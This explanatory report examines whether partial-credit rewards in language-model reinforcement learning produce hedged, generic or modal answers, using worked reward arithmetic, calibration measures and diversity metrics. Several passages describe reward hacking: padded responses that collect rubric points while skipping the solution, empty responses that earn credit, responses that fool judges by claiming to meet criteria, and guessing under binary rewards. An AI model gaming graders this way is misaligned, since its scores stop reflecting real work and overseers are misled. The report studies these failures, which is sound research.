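# Partial-credit rewards and the drift toward safe answers in language models

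## How models are trained on rewards, and the claim about partial credit

A large language model is a program that writes text by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Developers set the probabilities by training the model in several stages, the last of which is usually reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

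A binary reward is 1 for full success and 0 for everything else. A partial-credit reward, or graded reward, can take values in between, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Partial credit is appealing because a nearly right answer is usually worth more than a hopeless one. But if half-right answers earn half marks, a model might drift toward answers that are unlikely to fail completely because they are too heavily qualified to refute, would fit almost any question, or are the most common reply. Whether that happens, and whether partial credit is the cause, depends on details of how the training works.

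### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the training time, about 47 of 56 days for the larger reasoning model. The software processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from web text and scientific PDFs, and adjusts the model to predict each next token. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

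Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction task, but the model now trains on worked examples, each a prompt with a good response. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million of these examples, and other models wrote most of the responses.

Preference training comes next and uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model about fifty times smaller, so nobody had to compare them. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then trains the language model against the reward model's scores. DPO skips both steps and learns directly from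 the pairs, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which in this case used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The model trains on its own responses, which the grader only scores, so a response the model never produces can't be rewarded. The earlier stages can also change how cautious or varied a model's answers are, so caution in the final model is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

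### One update with four responses

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used way to update the policy. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is each response's advantage, which is roughly how far its reward is above or below the policy's current average reward for that prompt. GRPO then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a cap on how much a single update can change. A response with zero advantage has no direct effect on these probabilities.

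Suppose the prompt is a programming problem with ten tests, and four sampled programs pass ten, six, six and two of them. On a second, harder problem, four sampled programs pass six, six, two and two tests.

| Problem | Tests passed | Share-of-tests reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.75 |
| First | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
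| First | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First | 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 6 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

On the first problem, both rewards push the policy toward the program that works, but partial credit leaves the six-test programs alone, while the binary reward pushes them down as hard as it does the two-test program. On the second problem, the binary reward produces no update, while partial credit makes two programs that don't work more likely. This may lead to a working program or to more programs that pass six tests, and the table can't show which. It does show that partial credit makes a mediocre response more likely only while the policy's average reward is lower than that response's reward.

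The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the second problem that deviation is 0.2, so advantages of ±0.2 become ±1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that this step can increase the influence of partly working programs on training when fully working ones are scarce. Ettinger and colleagues left out the division because it gives extra weight to questions whose rewards barely differ.

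Many versions of the objective contain one more term, the KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another). It penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and it penalizes most heavily the responses that the reference model would almost never have given. This can slow a drift toward safe answers, but if the reference model already gave safe answers, the penalty will keep the policy near them. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight at 0.04. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty and described doing so as common practice, and Li and colleagues also trained without it.

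### Binary and partial-credit rewards

Li and colleagues' experiments use the same two rewards as the code example in the table. Their binary reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Their pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed. A program that fails one of ten tests earns 0 under the binary reward and 0.9 under the pass-rate reward.

Short factual answers are usually graded either by exact match with a reference answer or by word overlap. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used both to train a small model that looks things up in Wikipedia. Their overlap measure, token-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Uppsala University",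 then "University of Uppsala" has a precision of two thirds and a recall of 1, so it gets 0.8, while exact match gives it 0. Partial credit is the fairer grade there, but it also gives 0.5 to "Lund University", which is wrong.

A grader can score a long answer, such as a biography, by splitting it into separate claims, checking each one and rewarding the share that is correct. A biography with 15 correct claims out of 20 would earn 0.75, while a binary reward that allows no false claims would give it 0. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), for example, applies GRPO to a reward for factual accuracy.

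Rubrics extend the same idea to questions with no single right answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a second language model judges which of them a response meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. In one version of their method, essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (errors to avoid) 0.9, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric with one criterion of each kind has a total weight of 2.9. A response that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A response that misses the essential criterion but meets the other three gets the same score. A binary reward that required all four would give both responses 0.

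When a rubric lists faults, even an empty response can earn partial credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which a response earns the weight of every fault it avoids, and an empty response avoids them all. With three desired properties and one fault, all of equal weight, an empty response would score 0.25.

Tests, claims and rubric criteria are usually yes-or-no checks, and the partial credit comes from averaging their results. Developers can also use different kinds of reward in the same training run. The Olmo 3 team used binary rewards for mathematics and instruction-following tasks and a judge's score between 0 and 1 for chat tasks. For code, they tried both rewarding the share of tests passed and giving credit only when every test passed.

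### Why developers want partial credit

The main reason is the second problem in the table. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that when every response in a group gets the same label, all 0s or all 1s, GRPO computes an advantage of zero for each, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups and sampled new prompts to replace them. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it through this kind of training.

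This happens often on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 responses, the size Li and colleagues used, contains no success about 85% of the time. With 64 responses, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is still about 53%. Sampling these groups uses computing time but provides no training signal, on the problems where the model has most to learn. Partial credit provides some signal if the responses fail to different degrees.

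Strict checkers also miss correct answers. Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify, and ran several checkers on them. One rule-based checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers, and the best rule-based checker accepted 68.4%. A learned reward model at its most lenient setting accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. So the choice is partly between a grader that rejects correct answers and one that rewards wrong ones, and some of the apparent benefit of partial credit comes from avoiding the errors of a bad binary checker.

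Medical advice and essays may have no checker, so a rubric or a judge's rating is the natural option. Commercial tools offer partial credit too. OpenAI's guide to its graders, which the company is now phasing out, calls it "sometimes helpful" to give partial credit instead of a 0 or 1.

More training signal does not necessarily produce a better model. Li and colleagues found that partial credit gave no reliable gain in final performance on code, whereas Jayadas and colleagues found exact match was the worst of the three rewards they tested on a small search model.

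### The claim in four premises

A committal answer rules out alternatives and so can turn out wrong. "Safe" is a loose word for several ways of avoiding that risk, among them hedging, staying generic and repeating the most probable answer, and each needs its own measure. With that understood, the claim that partial credit makes language models play safe requires all of the following:

1. Some partial-credit rewards give a safe answer a higher score than a committal answer from the same knowledge.
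2. Training reaches the safe answer and stays there.
3. The graders that developers use in practice give such credit.
4. The trained models are measurably less committal, less varied or less well calibrated (their stated confidence agrees less with how often they are right), and they are so because of the grading and not for another reason.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic, but it depends on the words "from the same knowledge". A model that can't tell two diagnoses apart ought to say so, and its hedge is evidence against the reward only if it had grounds for a firmer answer. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related behaviour, "partial-credit gaming", under the rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues, in which needlessly long responses pick up points across many criteria but skip the steps that solve the problem. This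 padding is different from hedging, because a padded answer can be full of firm and false statements.

A reward can favour one answer while training ends up at another, so the second premise has to stand separately. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that outputs with a mediocre reward can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also showed in experiments that credit for partly correct outputs can hurt if the starting model produces those noticeably more often than fully correct ones, so the danger depends on the model as well as the reward.

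Partial-credit graders are in use. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tabulated nineteen rubric-guided methods for text, software agents, images and audio. The third premise also requires graders that reward answers with little content. There is at least one clear case in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where a judge gave high scores to responses that claimed to meet the rubric but omitted the required derivation.

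The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing two models that differ only in their reward. Most reports of bland or overcautious models don't include such a comparison. To make one, Jayadas and colleagues did nine training runs, using three rewards with three random seeds each, and kept the model, data, prompt and settings the same.

This report compares partial-credit rewards with binary rewards, which have side effects of their own. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, noted that training on binary rewards often collapses a model's spread of possible answers onto a single dominant one and gives the model an incentive to guess when unsure. Guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it, because a wrong guess and an honest "I don't know" both earn 0. OpenAI accordingly advises customers to choose tasks that a lucky guess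 won't solve. Because binary rewards often reduce variety too, a loss of variety after partial-credit training supports the fourth premise only if it exceeds the loss under a binary reward with the same model and data.

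## Hedged, generic, modal and calibrated answers told apart

Commitment, variety and calibration can change independently. A model might give the same blunt answer every time, hedge in many different wordings, or state its confidence accurately while telling the reader almost nothing. An experiment that detects a change in one can miss changes in the other two.

### One question answered in every way

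Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model's beliefs put 70% on Canberra, 25% on Sydney and 5% on Melbourne. It could reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of answer | Example | Chance that it is false, by the model's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Committal | "Canberra." | 30% |
| Committal, with stated confidence | "Canberra. I'm 70% sure." | 30% |
| Hedged, by listing options | "Sydney or Canberra." | 5% |
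| Hedged, by qualification | "It may be Canberra, though it's hard to be certain." | Close to zero |
| Generic | "The capital is an important centre of government." | Close to zero |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | Makes no claim about Australia |

A hedged answer carries qualifications, or covers options that can't all be true, so that little could show it wrong. For the capital of Australia, "Sydney or Canberra" is less hedged than "one of the big cities in the south-east", because it rules out Melbourne. A stated 70% differs from "may be" because anyone can check it by counting how many of a few hundred of the model's 70% answers were right.

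A generic answer fits many different questions about equally well. The one in the table would work for France or Peru, and it contains no hedging. OpenAI (2025) gives a longer example in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A user wants help with a Valentine's card to a husband, and the model writes about shared laughter, joy and challenges, which would suit almost any marriage. OpenAI counts this as a failure and would prefer that the model ask for some details first.

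A modal answer is the most probable answer in a stated distribution, so it can change with the distribution. This model gives "Canberra" the highest probability, but the modal answer among people who have never looked it up may well be "Sydney". The modal answer in a single model's samples also depends on whether researchers count wordings or meanings. If 60% of the samples name Canberra in six equally common phrasings, and 25% consist of the single word "Sydney", then the wrong answer is the most common wording even though most samples correctly name Canberra.

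Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. It is a property of a set of answers, so nobody can tell from one reply whether a model is calibrated.

### Hard cases

"It depends" is a good answer when the answer does depend on something and the model says what. A question about popular colleges in Rochester could mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota. OpenAI wants the model to assume New York, answer, and mention that it can switch to Minnesota. A question about the roster of "the giants" could refer to any of three sports teams, so the model should ask which one or cover all three unless the context settles it. A reply that lists colleges for both Rochesters makes two sets of claims, any of which can be wrong, so it commits the model to more than a single guess does. The reply "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives,"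 which OpenAI rejects as an answer to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, names no condition that would change the answer.

Answering "Sydney or Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia is true, but it leaves the reader to choose between them. If the model puts 70% on Canberra and 25% on Sydney, the answer hides its reason to prefer Canberra. If it puts 48% on one and 47% on the other, it has almost no reason to prefer either, and naming both is a fair report of its beliefs. A model that says Sydney and then corrects itself to Canberra also mentions both cities but commits to one, and OpenAI treats this as a minor issue. A grader that only searched for the word "Canberra" would pass all of these replies.

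Numerical ranges work like lists of options. When a model is asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects "127", which is more exact than the model's knowledge supports. A range from 1 to 10,000 would be a hedge.

Some questions have several right answers. If a user asks for a prime number below ten, "2, 3, 5 and 7" isn't a hedge, because all four are right. A model that always answers "7" is also right every time, but only repeated sampling would reveal that it has stopped giving the other three.

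A request for a random number from 1 to 10 is harder, because the ideal policy gives each number a probability of 10%. A model that always says "7" fails at the task, even though no single reply is wrong. Hedging ("it could be any of them") would fail differently, because it doesn't give a number.

If the question is "What is the capital of France?", the answer "Paris" is committal, and it is modal both among people and in the model's samples. It is also calibrated if the model states it with near certainty. More variety would only add errors, so a high share of identical answers can't be treated as a sign of damage without knowing which answers the question allowed.

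### Why "safe modal answers" joins two changes

People who complain that training makes models give safe, modal answers are describing two changes that can happen independently. One is that each response rules out less, and the other is that the model concentrates its probability on fewer responses.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example of an answer that is committal, common and wrong. A user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", and the model gives the hash of "hello", a hash that appears in many programming tutorials. An MD5 hash is a 32-character code computed from a piece of text, so giving a specific one rules out a very large number of alternatives.

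Verdicts on who is to blame can be just as repetitive. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge personal dilemmas from an online forum by choosing among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault". For 200 dilemmas they sampled 15 responses per model and computed the normalized entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all 15 agree and 1 when the five verdicts are equally common. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. A single dissenting verdict in 15 gives about 0.15, so the model must have returned the same verdict all 15 times for at least 70% of the dilemmas. Part of this consistency is due to the sampling settings, which kept randomness low. The prompt also demanded a verdict, and models chose the option of giving none mainly when the researchers removed that demand, so a test that forces a choice is weak evidence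 about hedging.

Hedges can also be common. The forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's report that its model Mythos Preview often hedges explicitly when people ask about its experiences. Frequent hedging need not come from flawed grading, since developers want some of it. OpenAI's Model Spec gives an uncertain reply as the ideal answer to "Are you conscious?" and describes this as a default chosen for practical reasons.

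Hedges can also be rare. If a model answers "Canberra" 98 times in 100 and "Canberra or Sydney" twice, its modal answer is committal and it hedges only occasionally. If training raised the number of hedges from two to thirty in 100, the model would become both less committal and more varied. In a study that measured only variety, this would look like an improvement.

### Calibrated but uninformative

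If 30% of a set of yes-or-no claims are true, a model that gives every claim a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second model gives half of the claims a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and 10% of the first half and 50% of the second half are true. The second model is also perfectly calibrated, but it is much more useful because it shows which claims are more likely to be true.

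The two models get different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The second model scores 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the other half, for an average of 0.17.

The score splits into three parts. Sort the claims into groups by stated probability. Let *w* be a group's share of all claims, *p* the probability the model stated for that group, *o* the fraction of the group that is true, and *b* the fraction of all claims that are true. Then:

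Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the sum over groups of *w*(*p* − *o*)². Despite the name, 0 is best, and it means perfect calibration.
- Resolution is the sum over groups of *w*(*o* − *b*)². It is high when the model's stated probabilities separate likely claims from unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the claims.

| What the model says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
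|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10% for one half, 50% for the other | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0% and 60% for the same two halves | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0% or 100%, always correctly | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The model that says 0% and 60% is overconfident but still scores better than the calibrated model that always says 30%. If training pushed a model toward the base rate, the model would pass a calibration test, and the change would show up only as a fall in resolution. Always answering 50% is a cruder kind of hedging that calibration tests do detect.

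With language models, the claim being scored is usually "my answer is right", so the base rate is the model's own accuracy. A model that gets half its answers right and always states 50% confidence has a Brier score of 0.25, while one that gets 90% right and always states 90% scores 0.09. In both cases, the stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A better Brier score after training may therefore come entirely from better accuracy, and researchers have to report resolution separately to find out. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its actual confidence, which is why some researchers have used the score as a training reward.

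### Measures of confidence and hedging

To compute calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This measure ignores resolution, and wide bins can also hide miscalibration. For example, a bin might hold 50 answers given with 62% confidence, of which 39 are right, and 50 given with 78% confidence, of which 31 are right. Average confidence is 70% and 70 of the 100 answers are right, so the measured error is zero, even though the model was right less often when it was more confident.

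Calibration measures also require a numerical confidence level, which ordinary answers seldom contain. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless asked and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". Researchers then have to translate these phrases into probabilities or prompt the model for a figure it wouldn't normally give.

Evaluators can also report how many questions a model answers together with its accuracy on those. If one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another answers 60 and gets 54 right, the second has an accuracy of 90%, with 24 fewer wrong answers but also 16 fewer right ones. To check whether the second model is better at answering the questions or only abstains more often, evaluators can compare its results with the first model's 60 most confident answers. If 54 of those are also right, then on this evidence the models differ only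 in how often they abstain.

Someone also has to decide whether "Sydney or Canberra" counts as an answer, and people find this kind of decision hard. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two annotators sort 100 free-form replies about the dilemmas into the five verdicts, and the two agreed on only 66.1%. One of the distinctions they disagreed on most was between "no one at fault", which is a judgment, and "no verdict", which is the lack of one. Agreement rose to 88.7% after the researchers reduced the labels to whether the reply blamed the narrator. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so agreement on ordinary replies may be higher.

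Counting hedge words takes little compute and needs no judge. In the same study, the researchers subtracted the number of uncertainty markers ("seems", "appears", "perhaps", "possibly") from the number of confidence markers ("clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly") and reported the difference per 100 words. "Possibly Canberra" scores −50, while "This clearly involves many factors" scores +20. "Sydney or Canberra" scores 0, the same as "Canberra". The count measures tone and is a poor measure of what an answer rules out. It works better for comparisons like the study's, which compared each explanation with the same model's explanation of the unaltered dilemma, because the model's usual tendency to say "perhaps" then cancels out.

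### Measures of variety

All measures of variety require several responses to the same prompt. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 responses per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 and applied several measures to them.

Embedding distance uses a second model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs of lists. It is 0 when all the responses mean the same. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" have nearly the same topic and wording, so their distance will probably be small even though only one can be true.

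The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. With 16 responses, it ranges from 1, when all are identical, to 16, when none resemble each other. Two unrelated answers given eight times each score 2, and a 15-to-1 split scores about 1.26. Because the score is computed from embeddings, it also has trouble detecting small differences that matter. It doesn't distinguish hedging from commitment, since repeating one hedge 16 times and repeating one firm answer 16 times both score 1.

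Contradiction-based diversity should handle the two capitals better. A classifier judges whether each pair of responses conflicts, agrees or merely differs, and the score rises with the number of conflicts. A model that hedged every time would score low, since vague statements rarely contradict each other. But conflict isn't always a good sign. On prompts about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that one version of Olmo 3 had lost 78% of the original model's embedding distance, while its responses still contradicted each other more than they agreed. They couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was just incoherent.

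Word counts can give a different result from both. For story prompts, the same version wrote stories with more varied wording than the original model's but more similar meanings. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, argued that embeddings and word-sequence counts both miss patterns that a person would notice. Their alternative has a language model read the responses in sequence and measures how surprising the last one still is. Random characters are always surprising, so they multiply the result by a coherence score to stop gibberish from counting as diverse. In a synthetic test with this correction, pure noise scored only 0.05, but with one of the two scoring models, scrambled text built from a few templates still scored higher (0.29) than coherent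 text of a few distinct kinds (0.19). On a benchmark of crowd-written response sets labeled as high or low diversity, their measure separated the labels with at most 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for embedding distance. Embedding distance is therefore a reasonable default, except for detecting differences between facts.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass@16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. It shows whether a model can still reach the right answer, which helps distinguish lost ability from lost variety, but it requires a checker and doesn't measure how reliable one attempt is. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 on a set of school mathematics problems. All of them had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%, though some solved only about half of the problems in one attempt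 and another solved 93%.

Variety can also fall because the model gives fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated embedding distance twice, once over all the responses and once over only the correct ones. A fall in the second figure means the model's correct answers have become less varied, which is the loss that matters for the claim about partial credit.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

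Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It condemns "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" as epistemic cowardice. Claude may still openly decline to share an opinion, but it may not disguise this as a vague answer. A model that hedges because hedging earned points in training isn't obviously trying to placate anyone, but it would break the rule about confidence. Anthropic acknowledged when publishing the document that the model's outputs might not always live up to it.

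OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its section on honesty covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged this edition "philosophically and practically similar" to an earlier one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

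The October 2025 edition was more specific, telling models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when the stakes are high. It also treated empty caution as a failure. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, for example, the model should pass on the reported reasons and note that neither company has confirmed them, rather than reply that it's all speculation. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. How sure a model should be before it drops the hedge depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one, and a training reward has to put a number on that difference.

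## Which answer each kind of reward makes best

OpenAI's ranking of outcomes can be turned into a reward by giving each outcome a score. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0.5, a hedged wrong answer 0.3 and a confident wrong answer 0. If a model is 70% sure of its answer, its expected reward is 0.70 for answering confidently, 0.65 for hedging (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.50 for not answering. At 50% the hedge is best, with 0.55, and at 30% not answering is best. With these numbers, the model should hedge when it is between 40% and 60% sure, so a reader who knew the scores could tell from a hedge roughly how sure the model was.

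Each figure is an expected reward, which is the sum of the rewards a response would earn in each possible case, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that case. This calculation directly tests the first premise (that some partial-credit rewards score a safe answer above a committal one based on the same knowledge), because it holds the model's probabilities fixed and changes only the reward. It assumes that the model has access to its own probabilities and always gives the response with the highest expected reward, though training may never produce such a model.

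Only some partial-credit rewards favour safe answers, and some binary rewards do too. Depending on its form, partial credit can reward a model most for hedging, leaving things out, padding its answer or committing to a definite one.

### The price of a safe answer

In the simplest case, a definite answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a safe response always earns *c*. The safe response might be "I don't know" or a vague reply that reliably meets a few of a rubric's criteria. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a definite answer earns *p* on average, so the safe response earns more whenever *p* is below *c*.

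Rewards that penalize wrong answers also set a confidence threshold for answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave models 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 10 when it is more than about 91% sure. With λ = 0, which is the ordinary binary reward, it should always answer.

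This is partial credit on a different scale. If we add λ to all three rewards and divide by 1 + λ, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns λ/(1 + λ), which is the *c* of the simplest case. A penalty of 10 for errors is therefore equivalent to credit of about 0.91 for abstaining. Training is also nearly the same, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Dividing by 1 + λ only makes the updates smaller, and it has no effect if GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

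Mohamadi and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a scheme by Jha and others, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*. Under this scheme, the model should abstain if its chance of being right is below (1 + *r*)/2. Jha's team tried values of *r* from −0.95 to 0.3, which put this threshold between 2.5% and 65%. Abstaining can thus be the best choice even when it earns a negative reward. At *r* = −0.5, for example, the model should abstain if it is less than 25% sure.

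So far a wrong answer has earned the lowest possible reward, but partial credit often gives it more than that. Suppose a rubric gives a right diagnosis 1, a vague reply with sound safety advice 0.6, and a wrong diagnosis with the same advice 0.4. If the model's diagnosis has probability *p* of being right, naming a disease earns *p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0.6 when *p* is above one third. If a wrong diagnosis earned 0, *p* would have to be above 0.6. In general, if a right answer earns 1, a vague one *c*, and a wrong one *b*, the threshold is (*c* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

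Partial credit for wrong answers therefore makes committing to a specific answer less risky, and if the grader scores vague and wrong answers equally, the model should always commit. In this set-up, hedging can earn a higher reward than committing only when a vague answer scores higher than a wrong one, which never happens under an ordinary binary reward.

### The best single number

Suppose a question has a numerical answer, and the model assigns a probability of 40% to 0, 15% to 4, 20% to 5 and 25% to 6. The table gives the expected reward of several answers under exact match and under two kinds of partial credit for close answers.

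| Answer | Exact match | 1 − distance/10 | 1 − distance²/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.40** | 0.69 | 0.836 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 0.75 | **0.932** |
| 4 | 0.15 | **0.77** | 0.924 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.896 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.848 |

Exact match favours 0, the most probable value (the mode). Credit based on distance favours 4, although 4 is the least likely of the four possible values. Each one-step increase from 0 up to 4 gains 0.1 if the truth is 4 or more, which has a probability of 60%, and loses 0.1 if the truth is 0, which has a probability of 40%. Beyond 4, each step is more likely to lose credit than gain it, because 55% of the probability lies at or below 4. With distance-based credit, the best answer is always the median, the point with at most half of the probability on either side.

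Squared-error credit penalizes large misses much more than small ones. The best answer under it is the mean, 3.1, even though the model assigns zero probability to 3.1 being correct.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) sets out these three results for language models. In one example, a model predicting the star rating of a keyboard review gives a 30% probability to one star, 30% to three and 40% to five. The best answer is five stars under exact match and three under a score based on distance.

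This case counts against the claim that partial credit produces the most common answer, because the binary reward favours the modal answer here, while credit for closeness favours a compromise. The compromise, "4", is no more hedged than "0", but it is safer because its largest possible error is 4 rather than 6. Someone deciding how many seats to book might prefer it, but it is a poor answer to a factual question because the model assigns a higher probability to each of the other three values.

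The three answers differ only if the model is unsure. Lukasik and colleagues used versions of Google's PaLM-2 to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and compared the median of 16 samples with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The median lowered the average error from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. They observed that the gains shrink as models grow, sometimes because larger models spread their probability over fewer answers. Any pull toward compromise answers should therefore be strongest on the questions that are hardest for the model.

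A score can also make a generic answer best. Gneiting (2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97) and about one eighteenth of the percentage error.

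The statistician lost narrowly on absolute error by reporting the mean, when the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. Reporting the median would have reduced the error to 0.86. The percentage result is more troubling because the best forecast under that score is the same tiny number every day, whatever the forecaster knows. Percentage error divides the miss by the actual price, which was often close to zero in this simulation, so a forecast that is too high can produce an enormous error, while a forecast of almost nothing produces an error of about 100%.

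### From numbers to sentences

The same reasoning applies to text if the grader measures similarity to a reference answer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses this principle to choose a model's output. It samples several responses, scores each against the others with the chosen measure, and keeps the one with the highest average. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this response as the medoid, or most central sample. With numbers and squared error, the procedure amounts to averaging the samples. *RELISH* (2026) mentions weighting a grid of candidate values as an alternative.

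Decoding does not change the model, but training on similarity to a reference should move the whole policy toward central responses, to the extent that the model's beliefs match the references. If the samples make the same generic points but differ in their details, the most central one may well be bland, because a detail that few others share lowers a sample's average similarity to the rest.

Still, the most probable output is not obviously better. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) cites studies in which a model's probabilities did not reliably predict what people preferred. In machine translation, *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) pointed out that an empty translation would usually score very badly under minimum Bayes risk because it is so unlike the other samples, which means that scoring by similarity can penalize empty outputs as well as unusual ones.

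### Two cities for the price of one

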